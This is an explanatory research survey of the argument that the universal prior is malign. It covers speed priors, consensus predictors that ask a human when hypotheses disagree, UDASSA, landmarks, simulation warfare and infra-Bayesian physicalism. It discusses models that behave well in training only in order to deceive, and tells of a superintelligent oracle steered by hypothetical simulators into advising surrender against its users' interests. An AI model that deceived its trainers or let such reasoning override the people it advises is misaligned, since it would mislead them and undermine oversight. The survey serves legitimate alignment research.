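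He reduces the dispute to comparing the length of the simulators' physics with the length of a pointer to the predictor in our universe. He had assumed the pointer cancelled out, because the simulators have to specify the same planet. He now thinks they can skip most of that specification by considering only decision-makers.

Wyeth also argues that the simulators' advantage should be limited. Their physics produces intelligent life that fills its universe, so a program that contains this physics can define intelligence in a few more bits. A true hypothesis could use that definition to find the predictor in our universe, so its pointer can't be much longer than a description of the simulators' physics. This limits the number of bits needed to locate the learner. It doesn't obviously limit the number needed for translation, since a definition of intelligence doesn't specify how to read the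 charges in a robot's memory as ones and zeros.

Running more simulations doesn't automatically help either. In the discussion that led to the post, Wei Dai imagined a civilisation running a trillion simulations of our world. Wyeth denies that this makes the hypothesis a trillion times more probable. A program has to specify which simulation it reads, and an index into a trillion of them takes 40 bits. There are about 2^40 such programs, each with 2^(−40) of the weight that a single simulation would have, so their total weight is about the same.

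Most of the remaining obstacles he lists are doubts about the argument's premises, but he adds that rival simulators may find it hard to coordinate because they can't model each other exactly. Abram Demski added that life probably has to evolve quickly, because a late time can take many bits to specify. Some late times, though, have very short descriptions. A commenter on nostalgebraist's question gave the example of step 10^1000, a number with more than 3,300 binary digits. Simulators could wait for such a step if their civilisation lasted that long.

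Dai had also suggested that simulators could stop each simulation after interfering and start a new one from the undisturbed history, so that their weight never declined. Wyeth replies that a complete hypothesis must also specify when they interfere. Only about a million moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, and moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes. A learner that passes enough of them without interference should eventually conclude that it isn't in this kind of simulation. Wyeth thinks this could take many years, during which the possibility of interference might still affect important decisions.

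He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". He notes that any robot we could build would have to use an approximation, and that the argument may or may not apply to approximations. He also isn't sure whether the question matters for AI alignment at all.

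## Priors that charge for computation, and predictors that wait for consensus

In the worked comparison, the malign hypothesis leads by 100 bits because the simulators replace a 400-bit bridge rule with a short output channel. A designer who wants to keep the bridge rule could change the prior so that it penalises simulating a civilisation more heavily, or leave the prior alone and make the learner ask for help whenever its plausible hypotheses disagree.

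### Charging for running time

A speed prior penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. A simple version gives each program p a cost in bits of

cost(p) = length(p) + log₂(time(p)),

where time(p) is the number of steps p takes to print the data. The program's weight is 2^(−cost(p)), so every doubling of the running time halves it. A million steps cost about 20 bits, and 10^120 steps cost about 399.

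Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the original Speed Prior because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which he thinks conflicts with our intuitive notion of simplicity. Under his prior, all data that take more than about n units of computing resources have a combined probability of 1/n. Filan, Leike and Hutter proved the first bounds on how well such priors predict in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). Their variant can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in time polynomial in the amount of data. Unlike the universal prior, it is computable, but their upper bound on its computation time is doubly exponential, which is far too slow for a real learner.

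Suppose that simulating our universe up to the present takes 10^120 steps, while a rough model that predicts each camera frame from the last few takes 10^12. The prior penalizes the simulation by 399 bits for computation time and the rough model by 40, which shifts the odds by 359 bits towards the rough model. This is a small handicap, because the camera could supply 359 bits of evidence for the simulation almost at once if the simulation predicts better.

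The handicap matters more between the true hypothesis and the malign one, because they make the same predictions until the simulators deviate. In the worked comparison, the true hypothesis had 600 bits, and running it for 10^120 steps raises its total to about 999. The malign program has to run another universe in which machines simulate ours. If this takes 10^150 steps, its total rises from 500 bits to 998, and its lead almost disappears. The extra layer of simulation cancels a lead of k bits if it makes the program 2^k times slower, so a 1,000-fold slowdown cancels only about ten bits.

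Simulators might avoid most of this slowdown. In a 2017 post, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor doubts that speed priors would be enough. She argues that a program can reason abstractly about whether aliens control its surroundings without simulating a universe atom by atom, and that such reasoning can be short and fast. A commenter asked how the program could know what the aliens would write without simulating them. It would have to infer this from general facts about what such civilisations want.

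Christiano has another reason to expect agents to do well under a speed prior. Suppose the laws of physics take 200 bits to write down, but a fast approximate model takes 10,000 because it contains many special-purpose shortcuts. Instead of including the fast model directly, a program can contain the laws and some scientists, who then derive the shortcuts. Even if that takes 10^60 steps, the speed prior's penalty for the running time is only about 200 bits. Cohen replied that the prior also contains programs that do science without any plan to deceive, and that these should be shorter. Christiano thinks the simplest program that reasons well is likely to have goals of its own, which would make it potentially malign.

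### What the charge does to true physics

In the example above, the time penalty on the true hypothesis is 399 bits, but the real penalty could be much larger. A commenter in the discussion *It's the program length that matters not it's time or memory performance* thought that a time penalty on the standard model was probably large, because simulating quantum mechanics seems to take exponential time. If simulating N interacting particles takes about 2^N steps on an ordinary computer, the penalty is about N bits. A camera contains something like 10^24 atoms, so the penalty for an exact simulation of the camera alone would be about 10^24 bits.

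A learner with this prior would give almost no weight to the hypothesis that the world is quantum-mechanical throughout. It would prefer a model with cruder laws that predicts nearly the same pictures. This may not matter to a predictor, but it could matter to an agent that has to find diamonds or paperclips in its model of the world. Defining the prior on a quantum computer should remove most of the penalty, though it wouldn't help if the true laws were hard to simulate for some other reason.

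A steeper penalty on running time would restrain the simulators more. Taylor reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. Weight sharing means using the same parameters at many points in a computation, as when an image-recognition network applies one small filter across a whole picture. Without it, every step of computation needs its own parameters, so a program's penalty grows in proportion to its running time rather than to the logarithm of its running time. A trillion steps of scheming would then add on the order of a trillion bits, compared with 40 under the logarithmic penalty. But simulating our universe would add about 10^120 bits, so the learner would become safer from simulators by losing the ability to represent a universe at all.

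Even a strong preference for speed may not exclude agents. The literature review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) considers using such a preference against trained models that might behave well in training only because it serves some other goal. The hope is that deception takes extra computation, since the model has to plan it as well as do its task. The review reports Paul Colognese's argument for limiting the average number of steps over many inputs instead of the maximum. With a maximum of 1,000 steps per input, a model that needs only 100 for an easy input has 900 left for planning deception.

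The review's main objection is that searching for a suitable program each time may be the fastest way to handle many different tasks. A fast search tends to find simple programs, which brings back the problems of a simplicity prior. The review cites a proof sketch by alignment researcher Evan Hubinger for tasks that consist of sequences of decisions. Hubinger argues that if a deceptive solution is possible for some task in the set, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

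### Kosoy's combined prior

In a comment on Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested penalizing computation only in the bridge rule. The inner alignment problem is that a learning process may select a model with goals of its own. Kosoy had just conceded to Christiano that a simulation hypothesis can compress the bridge rule "by a lot", because it explains why the learner finds itself at a point suitable for an attack.

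Her reasoning is that physics probably has a short description but may take a very long time to run, while bridge rules are probably quick to apply but may take many bits to describe. A prior that treats them alike gives simulators a reason to make the bridge shorter. Her alternative samples a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program h from the universal prior.
2. Draw a number n from a distribution that often gives very large values, such as one in which the probability of n is proportional to n^(−1−α) for a small α.
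3. Draw a finite automaton with n states, choosing its transition table uniformly at random.
4. Feed the output of h into the automaton, whose output is the predicted data.

A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states according to a table. It takes only one step per symbol, but its table can be enormous. If α is 0.1, the automaton has about a 24 percent chance of having at least a million states. The program h supplies the physics, and the automaton supplies the bridge rule. Since every hypothesis comes with a large allowance for its bridge rule, Kosoy expected that simulators would no longer gain by shortening their own bridge rules.

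The combined prior differs from the ordinary universal prior by at most a constant factor, but the advantage it is meant to remove is also at most a constant factor. Kosoy hoped to prove that two agents in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar beliefs, but she offered only a sketch.

Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem with "giant" universes. The program h could run every possible program, and the automaton could pick out the output of the right one. If the automaton's complexity weren't penalized, this hypothesis could reproduce any data with little penalty. Kosoy answered that it is penalized. Picking out a program of k bits takes a particular automaton of about k states, and a random automaton with m states contains that automaton with a probability of roughly m^(−k). With k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, that is 10^(−600), far below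 the 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30), that the program would get if h contained it directly.

This seems to deal with giant universes, but the same estimate counts against the proposal. With a million states, a bridge that depends on 100 particular states needs about 2,000 bits, while one that depends on five needs about 100. Simulators could therefore still save many bits by making their output easy to read. The proposal would work if a huge number of different automata could all read our camera correctly, since their probabilities would add up, but this has yet to be shown.

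In the same exchange, Christiano worried more generally that simulators could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, such as a failure to make the anthropic update or a poor choice of programming language. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, because a biased prior favours simulators whose own universe fits the bias. Those simulators will tend to share the bias, so they will aim at other universes that fit it and put less weight on ours.

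Christiano prefers to give the learner a better prior from the start. He argues that a universal prior contains other priors, because a short program can describe an agent that thinks about which worlds are likely. Before seeing any data, that agent can make something like the anthropic update, so it puts more weight on the real world than a prior that draws programs at random does. The data then favour the hypothesis containing the agent, and the learner comes to rely on the agent's predictions.

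If the learner's own prior were as good as the agent's, the agent would have no such advantage. Christiano's standard is that when someone inside a hypothesis notices that a certain class of decisions is more important, the learner should notice it too. This addresses the source of the simulators' advantage, whereas a running-time penalty only offsets it. But the standard doesn't include a method for meeting it, and doing so could require reasoning about possible worlds as skilfully as a civilisation that has studied them for a very long time.

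### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

A consensus predictor accepts that the true hypothesis may start behind. It keeps every hypothesis whose weight exceeds a threshold and acts only as far as they agree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, develop this idea for an imitator that learns to choose actions as a human demonstrator would. The environment never restarts, so the imitator cannot practise and undo its mistakes, but it can hand any decision to the demonstrator. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

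1. It weights each model of the demonstrator by its prior weight times the probability that the model gave to the demonstrator's actual choices so far.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The threshold α is a small number.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
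4. It takes each action with that lowest probability and uses the probability left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose three models remain, and they assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to turning left and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 to turning right. The lowest probability for each action is 0.1, so the imitator turns left 10 percent of the time, turns right 10 percent of the time, and asks the demonstrator the other 80 percent. If the demonstrator's answers eliminate the third model, the lowest probabilities become 0.8 for left and 0.1 for right, and the imitator asks only 10 percent of the time.

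As long as the true model remains in the set, a malign model cannot make the imitator take an action that the demonstrator would never take. The true model assigns that action a probability of zero, so the lowest probability across the set is also zero. The malign model can only make the imitator query the demonstrator, and if the answer contradicts the malign model's prediction, that model loses weight.

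The guarantee assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. If its prior weight is w, Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to one hundredth of w makes this 99 percent. They also prove that the questions become rare. If there are A possible actions and q is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of q³ over all time is at most

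A · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

Another theorem shows that if an event, such as a disaster, would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator choosing every action, then the probability that it happens while the true model remains in the set is also small. The upper bound on this probability can still be much higher than the original probability. The theorem requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

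Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm on an invented travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. The imitator has 531,441 models of how the agent chooses. Clients quit if they can tell that the recommendations follow the wrong pattern. With α at 10^(−14), the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions over 32,768 time steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. Clients need recommendations in three eighths of those steps, so the imitator asked in about 4 percent of the steps where it had to choose. The test included no deceptive models.

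### A gap of 10 bits and a gap of 100

The number of questions depends on how far the true hypothesis trails the malign ones in prior probability. Kosoy's simplified version, in the comments on Cohen's post, makes this easy to calculate. Predictions are binary and hypotheses are deterministic. The designer assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least δ, and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The predictor discards every hypothesis with a prior probability below δ. It outputs a value if the hypotheses predicting it outweigh those predicting the other value by more than ε, or if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it. Otherwise it asks.

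A lead of more than ε is safe because the malign hypotheses aren't heavy enough to have produced it alone. While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, each question arises from a near tie, so the answer eliminates about half the weight. This phase takes about log₂(1/ε) questions. After that, each question may eliminate only one hypothesis with a weight of δ, and there are at most about ε/δ of them. The total is roughly

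log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 1 percent, the first term is only about 7. The second term depends on the gap in bits, as the table shows. The last row applies the formula from Cohen and colleagues to two actions, with w equal to 2^(−10) or 2^(−100) and α set to one hundredth of w.

| | True hypothesis trails by 10 bits | True hypothesis trails by 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio ε/δ | 1,024 | about 10^30 |
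| Questions under Kosoy's limit | about 1,000 | about 10^30 |
| Time at one question a minute | 17 hours | about 2 × 10^24 years |
| Proved limit on the sum of q³ | about 5 × 10^19 | about 10^128 |

With a gap of 10 bits, a person could answer the questions in a few days. With a gap of 100 bits, no amount of help would be enough. The last row shows that the theorem for uncertain demonstrators doesn't guarantee a practical number of questions even at 10 bits, because its limit grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. The travel agency needed far fewer questions than the theorem allows, so the limit may be very loose.

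Asking many questions before relying on the imitator would help with ordinary errors. If half the models predict one action and half another, a single answer roughly doubles the weight of the true model. But the questions wouldn't remove simulators who predict correctly until an important decision.

Christiano gives "significant probability" to a ratio of 2^100 or more. He argues that if models take a trillion bits to describe, a gap of 100 bits is one part in ten billion, which wouldn't be surprising. If a malign program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, adding up to 100 bits to it also gives about 2^100 variants that don't exceed the true program's length. If each variant deviates at a different time, the predictor may have to make a query for each of them.

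Cohen's best guess was that the true model is shorter than a malign one, because a malign model must contain a part that computes the right answer. Christiano replied that a part of a program can be longer than the program. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, which is how a simple universe can produce a detailed model of a person. This reply is correct, but it shows only that a malign model could be much shorter than the true one.

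They also disagreed about how many questions the malign models would force. Cohen pointed out that one question is enough to expose a single malign model, even one with 2^100 times the weight of the true model. To use up all the questions the demonstrator is willing to answer, many models would have to deviate at different times, and those that deviated early would be eliminated for the others' benefit. Cohen expected most of them to choose the same few important moments, so that one answer would eliminate many at once. Christiano answered that a model gains nothing by deviating when the predictor is almost certain to ask. If the predictor can ask a billion questions and there are two billion malign models, there will still be good opportunities to deviate when it probably won't ask, and competent models will find them.

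### What a consensus requires

A predictor has to run the hypotheses it compares. Christiano expects efficient learning algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so requiring consensus could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. A factor of 1,000 would be a heavy burden, and a factor of 10^30 is infeasible. Kosoy suggested training a population of neural networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger doubted that this would be enough, because networks from the same training process tend to make the same mistakes. Cohen claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

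The designer also has to choose the threshold without knowing w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to estimate it. If the threshold is too high, the true model may drop out of the set, in which case the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too low, the imitator queries too often.

Finally, waiting for consensus works only if someone can answer the system's question and the delay is safe. A predictor of telescope readings can wait for the next reading, but a planner considering an irreversible action may have nobody to ask who knows what the result would be. Christiano also suggested that many systems might stop and ask at the same moment, leaving people unable to respond to all of them.

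A comment on Taylor's post combines the two approaches by dividing the problem into two tiers. The designer first brings the true hypothesis to roughly the same weight as the malign ones, then makes the agent cautious where the hypotheses still disagree. For the first tier, the commenter suggests letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using few bits. The bridge rule could then begin with an instruction to find where this code is running, which is close to the idea behind infra-Bayesian physicalism.

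## Priors that weigh worlds by where the observer sits

An instruction such as "find where this code is running" saves bits by changing how the bridge rule picks out the learner. A prior can instead keep an objective description of the world and add a separate term for the observer's position in it. This makes the penalty for specifying a location explicit, but a large world may contain many places where an observer would have the same data, so we also have to decide how to weigh them. Simulators can gain weight by making many copies of their target if all these places count equally, while a single copy in a conspicuous place may be enough if places with short descriptions count for more.

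### Hutter's two programs

We can write Hutter's criterion for excluding the string of whole numbers as a formula, where q is the program that generates the universe and s is the program that extracts the observer's data. Among all pairs that reproduce the data so far, Hutter chooses the one with the smallest total

Length(q) + Length(s)

and uses it to predict what comes next. The program s is a bridge rule, since it contains the observer's location and powers of perception. If a theory involves chance, Hutter adds −log₂ P, where P is the probability the theory gives to the data. A thousand fair coin tosses therefore add 1,000 bits to any theory that treats them as random.

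Hutter applies the criterion to the astronomical tables available in 1600. A geocentric model describes the sky more or less as we see it, so s can be simple. A heliocentric model needs a longer s to convert orbits around the Sun into positions seen from a moving Earth. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one is better only if its simpler physics saves more bits than the conversion adds. In an invented example where the physics saves 300 bits and the conversion adds 100, the heliocentric model is 200 bits shorter overall. If the geocentric model also makes errors, it needs a table of corrections, which widens the gap.

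Counting program length this way also limits what a theory gains by postulating more universes. A short program can run every possible program and so generate every computable universe. But s then has to pick out our universe, which requires a copy of q. The total length is that of the ordinary theory plus a constant, so the larger theory is slightly worse.

To justify the preference for short theories, Hutter assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are equally likely to be in the universe of any program up to some large maximum length. The padding argument for the universal prior then implies that we are most likely in the simplest universe that fits our observations. For simplicity, the proof considers only observers who see their whole universe, so it supports counting the bits in q. The argument for counting the bits in s is still that theories are useless if they don't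 locate the observer.

Counting the observer's location separately doesn't protect a learner from simulators. Their universe and its output channel are also a pair of programs. In the earlier worked comparison, that pair took 500 bits and the true pair took 600, so the simulators' pair would rank first under Hutter's criterion. The division may also be artificial, because the shortest program that prints the data doesn't have to consist of a world followed by a location. It could use the same bits for both, for instance if a number in the laws of physics was also the observer's coordinate. The total length would still be well defined, but we couldn't say how much of it specified the location.

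### A weight for each moment of experience

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", applies the universal prior directly to experiences. Wei Dai proposed the idea in the late 1990s on the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. According to Issa Rice's notes page *UDASSA*, Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011 before learning of Dai's version.

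The basic unit is an observer-moment, which Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines as one moment of an observer's consciousness. If we scanned a brain at one moment and encoded the result as a string of bits, the universal prior would give the string a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is its description length. The self-selection assumption is that this weight measures how likely you are to find yourself in that moment. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, treats the universal distribution as an account of what exists and the self-selection assumption as, roughly, an account of what we can know.

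This definition doesn't mention a physical world, but *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, a message to the same list, explains why it probably involves worlds anyway. A brain state is very complex, but a short program can run a universe, and another short program can then locate the observer and print the brain state. The message offers the guess that no other program so short could produce an observer-moment. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024), a related proposal in the foundations of physics, also puts the question of what one should expect to experience next ahead of the question of what is true of the world.

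UDASSA can handle infinite universes. If infinitely many observers have your data, and their locations take 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on to specify, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity. This weighting also limits the advantage of theories with huge populations. If we count observers equally, a theory with a trillion times as many people in our situation can gain a factor of a trillion. Under UDASSA, the bits needed to index those people roughly cancel the gain, as in Wyeth's reply about a trillion simulations.

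UDASSA also has dominance, the property behind the universal prior's error bounds. LessWrong's *UDASSA* entry notes that the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and any other sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on the other assumption's complexity. If a computable rule for distributing probability over observer-moments takes 30 bits to describe, UDASSA gives every observer-moment at least about 2^(−30) of the weight that the rule gives it. A person who prefers the other rule therefore loses at most about 30 bits by using UDASSA, however much data they see.

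### Unequal observers

These benefits depend on weighting identical observers unequally. Rice points out that if one person's location takes k more bits to specify than another's, the first person gets 2^(−k) times the second's weight, although both feel equally real. A person's weight could also change as they walk around.

Such weights can lead to odd bets. Suppose eight identical people wake in numbered rooms without knowing their own number. The code for room 1 takes one bit, the code for room 2 takes two, and so on, except that rooms 7 and 8 both take seven. Each person thinks there is a 50 percent chance of being in room 1, so each pays $40 for a ticket that pays $100 there. The group spends $320 and receives $100. People who gave each room a probability of one in eight would have refused the bet.

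A defender can reply that this code is unrealistic, because a program that specifies that there are eight rooms can use three bits for each, which makes the weights equal. But we don't know which rule the shortest program uses, and plausible rules give different answers. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember the earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. If each of the three possible wakings takes the same number of bits to locate, the answer is 1/3. If the program uses one bit for the coin and a second bit for the day only after tails, heads has a weight of 1/2 and each tails waking has 1/4, so the answer is 1/2. Rice leaves open which answer UDASSA gives. UDASSA determines an answer in principle, but we have no reliable way to estimate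 it, which is a serious weakness in a theory meant for working out where we are.

The weights also cover strings that aren't minds. Rice's notes mention the number 3, which has a very large weight because its description is short, and suggest that a utility function could ignore it. If we need preferences to decide which weights matter, it is less clear what the probabilities are for.

### Why Dai gave it up

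By September 2007, Dai had moved away from UDASSA for related reasons, which he explained in two messages that he later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. In the first, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer, and all the copies give the same answer. Across the ten outcomes, 91 copies see a world where the die landed on 0, and nine see one where it didn't. Counting copies equally, you should be 91 percent confident that it landed on 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that supports his family in nine outcomes out of ten. He concludes that his choice should depend on the weight of the outcomes he cares about, not the weight of his observer-moments.

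A commenter replied that the universal prior should still give 0 a probability of only 10 percent, because a program needs about log₂(90) extra bits (6.5) to specify which clone you are. This seems right if the copies are equally hard to find, so the example is a better objection to counting copies than to weighing them by description length. Another commenter accepted the 91 percent as a subjective probability but still agreed with Dai's answer, since a bet made for one's family need not follow the odds of one's own experience.

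In the second message, *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, Dai (2007) turns to the universal prior itself. He argues that an objective measure based on it would need one privileged universal machine, and that nobody knows what could justify choosing one. He also objects that computable structures are a small part of mathematics. If uncomputable structures might exist, a decision-maker has to give them some weight, which the universal prior doesn't do. He tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, but then he had to choose a set theory, and some conceivable structures were still missing. He worried that an AI built on UDASSA would never accept that something uncomputable existed, whatever evidence it saw.

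Dai came to think that no objective measure was necessary. The weights could express how much an agent cares about each outcome, so they could differ between agents. This view fits updateless decision theory, which doesn't require an agent to decide which of its copies it is. Dai still regarded UDASSA as a stepping stone to a more general account of rationality.

### Building a landmark

If locations with shorter descriptions have more weight, simulators have a reason to make their simulations easy to find. Suppose a universe contains 2^40 equally simple places where an observer might be, so that picking out one takes 40 bits. If the universe also contains a conspicuous object that takes 15 bits to describe, and a position next to it takes another five, an observer there can be located in only 20 bits. That observer has 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of an observer in an ordinary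 place.

The landmark matters when only a few places have the same data, which is the usual case for a learner with a long and distinctive history. If observers in all 2^40 ordinary places had the same data, their combined weight would be a million times that of the observer beside the landmark, so an observer with that data should not expect to be beside it.

Simulators can therefore build a landmark, put a row of simulations next to it, and write each target's data in an easily read form. A program that reads the data from one simulation must describe the landmark and give the simulation's number in the row. The table assumes that the physics and the translation into data take the same number of bits in every case.

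| Where the program reads the data | Bits for the location | Weight compared with the real target |
|---|---|---|
| Real target in an ordinary place | 40 | 1 |
| Only simulation beside the landmark | 20 | about 1,000,000 |
| One of 1,024 simulations beside it | 30 | 1,024 |
| One of 2^40 simulations beside it | 60 | about 1/1,000,000 |

The simulators have the advantage if they choose fewer than about a million targets. They can't capture every observer, but they don't need to, because they can use the anthropic update to identify the ones about to make important decisions.

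Rice's notes mention a giant arrow and a black hole as possible landmarks, while in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, Matolcsi quotes a friend's joke that creating the hottest object in the known universe "was surely a great benefit to our souls". A commenter corrected the physics, since the Large Hadron Collider works at about 10^13 electronvolts, but astronomers study cosmic particles with at least 10^18, 100,000 times as much. A civilisation that wants its landmark to be the most energetic event in its universe must therefore exceed the energies found in nature. It could do so after the prediction, though. Another commenter noted that a future landmark also raises the weight of earlier moments, since a program can find it and then count backwards.

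Poor readability has the opposite effect. Rice's notes discuss a thought experiment by the computer scientist Andy Drucker, in which a computer simulates a brain in encrypted form and the only key is in another galaxy. A program that extracts the mind must locate both the computer and the key. If locating each takes 40 bits, the mind's weight falls from 2^(−40) to 2^(−80).

The people who run the real learner could in principle defend it by building a landmark beside it. But the landmark would have to be easier to describe than anything a much older civilisation could build, possibly one in a universe with simpler laws.

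### Simulation warfare

Giving each copy equal weight removes the reward for putting copies in a conspicuous location, but it creates a reward for making many of them. Taylor describes how this could defeat a naturalized inductor, a predictor that treats itself as a physical object. People give the inductor a string of sensor data, x, and ask for the bits that come next. A person in a sealed room will think for a year and then produce those bits, so a correct prediction would reveal the person's conclusions a year early.

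A naturalized inductor could make the anthropic update itself by considering all the inductors in the world that receive x and estimating what they receive next. Simulators would then no longer gain by making the update first.

Alien civilisations could still change the population of inductors. In what Taylor calls simulation warfare, they guess plausible values of x, build their own naturalized inductors and feed each one a guessed value followed by bits of their choosing. These bits might form a message that manipulates whoever reads the prediction. Suppose 1,000 values of x are plausible and the aliens build a billion inductors, a million for each value. An inductor on Earth has then seen the same data as a million of the aliens' inductors, and if it counts them all equally, it predicts the aliens' message with near certainty.

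This attack doesn't depend on short programs or simple universes, but the aliens must exist and spend real resources. The universal prior, by contrast, gives weight even to civilisations that are only mathematical possibilities. The inductor's reasoning contains no obvious mistake. A commenter on Taylor's post observed that if aliens probably made copies of you that will see something strange in the next hour, it is rational to take seriously the possibility that you will see it too.

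Taylor argues that even if we could recognise simulated people as unreal and exclude them, the aliens could use real planets instead. They could turn some of the many available galaxies into "zoos", with planets like those on which life evolves naturally, and use nanobots to influence what the person in the sealed room says. Most physical Earths would then produce the aliens' message.

Taylor next considers weighing inductors by their influence. An Earth where life arose naturally can affect far more of the universe than one in a zoo, so its inductor should count for more. But the designer must know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If the measure of importance wrongly values some useless region of space, the aliens can give their zoos access to it. Taylor was pessimistic about getting the measure right before the system could do induction, and reports that Christiano was too.

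The same commenter thought an agent with the right goals wouldn't need a separate measure. If the real agent can affect far more than its copies, an agent that cares about consequences will act as though it is the real one. But giving it the right goals is difficult. If it learns them by watching a human teacher, aliens who corrupt its predictions about the teacher also corrupt its goals. The commenter suggested the agent could instead learn what the teacher wants over the near future, giving little weight to times when its hypotheses disagree about the teacher's behaviour. Taylor thought this was a decent approach if intermediate goals were enough.

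### Matolcsi's oracle

Matolcsi makes the general argument with a story about a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts observable results. Humanity, in a dispute with neighbouring aliens, must choose between war and surrendering territory. It asks the oracle how likely the president is to approve of each choice ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better option.

But the oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle at a critical moment take little compute, so there may be millions of them for every real case. Some simulators would use them to influence real oracles, by showing the president's approval whenever the simulated oracle recommends what the simulators want. In the story, the oracle concludes that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects to observe approval if it recommends surrender, and does so.

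None of these steps uses the Solomonoff prior. Matolcsi introduces it only because an infinite universe may contain infinitely many real and simulated oracles, so their proportions are undefined without some way of weighing them. Under the Solomonoff prior, simulators can run one simulation in an easily described place instead of running millions. Matolcsi calls weighing moments by description length "very wacky" but has no better proposal. He says that if simulators can't evolve in very simple universes or can't find the output channel, the argument can rely instead on simulators in universes like ours who run more simulations.

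Matolcsi gives two reasons why the oracle's advice is bad. One is that the oracle and the people it advises have different evidence. A farmer on the border can argue that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to mislead an oracle, so his world is probably real. The oracle may be in a simulation that contains only the oracle and its observations, and it knows the farmer only through one sentence.

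He considers the other reason more important. The people asked for a probability when they should have asked for one weighted by the stakes. Suppose there are a million simulated oracles for each real one, and the right decision is worth one unit in each simulation and 10^12 units in reality. The oracle is almost certainly simulated, but the stakes in the real case are a million times larger than in all the simulations combined. Someone who cares about the total should choose war. Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks he is probably in a short simulation whenever he writes about simulations, but he bets and acts almost as if he weren't. Offers of real resources in the simulators' own universe could change his decision, and he would consider that a fair trade.

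Expected value protects an agent only if the agent can estimate the stakes, so the problem Taylor found in choosing a measure of importance remains. This protection also applies only when the system chooses actions or reports expected values. An oracle that answers questions about its own future observations can still be manipulated, even if its only goal is accuracy.

Commenters questioned whether simulators would influence even this oracle. One argued that, without evidence about who the simulators are, any demand is as likely as its opposite. Humans who had won the conflict might also run simulations to counter the aliens'. Matolcsi replied that nearly all simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and then serves them, so their demands wouldn't cancel completely. This reply assumes the oracle can learn something about simulators' values, which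 another commenter doubted, however much computing power it had. Matolcsi agreed that ordinary training wouldn't produce an oracle that reasons like this, and treats the story mostly as a thought experiment.

Before changing his mind about Christiano's argument, Wyeth commented that Matolcsi had generalised it correctly but that both versions were too informal to accept. The main question is probably how a reasoner should weigh its copies. Counting them equally makes it vulnerable to mass simulation, and weighing them by description length makes it vulnerable to landmarks. A reasoner can take simulation seriously without adopting either rule. An updateless agent can avoid asking which copy it is, and in infra-Bayesian physicalism the number of copies has no meaning.

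## The bridge transform: finding the agent by asking which programs the universe runs

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), from Kosoy and Appel's November 2021 paper of the same name, removes the bridge rule from the hypothesis. A hypothesis describes a world without mentioning anyone's observations. The agent knows its own source code and searches the described world for that code. If the code is running there on certain inputs, the agent expects to observe those inputs. Treutlein's behavioural search had a similar aim, but the designer first had to decide which physical events count as inputs and outputs. Kosoy and Appel try to avoid that decision by defining what it means for a world to run a program. Their definition uses an operation called the bridge transform, which needs a more general kind of belief than a probability distribution.

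### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism represents a belief as a set of probability distributions. The set expresses Knightian uncertainty, meaning the agent treats every distribution in it as possible and doesn't rank them. The agent picks the action whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 percent. Getting soaked is a loss of 10 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 5. Without the umbrella, the expected loss is between 2 and 6. The worst case is greater than 5, so the agent takes the umbrella. An agent that used the midpoint, 40 percent, would expect to lose 4 without the umbrella and would leave it at home. Such sets are called credal sets in the older theory of imprecise probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026)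 credits Levi and Walley with much of that theory, and notes that infra-Bayesianism extends it by allowing a constant offset alongside the probabilities.

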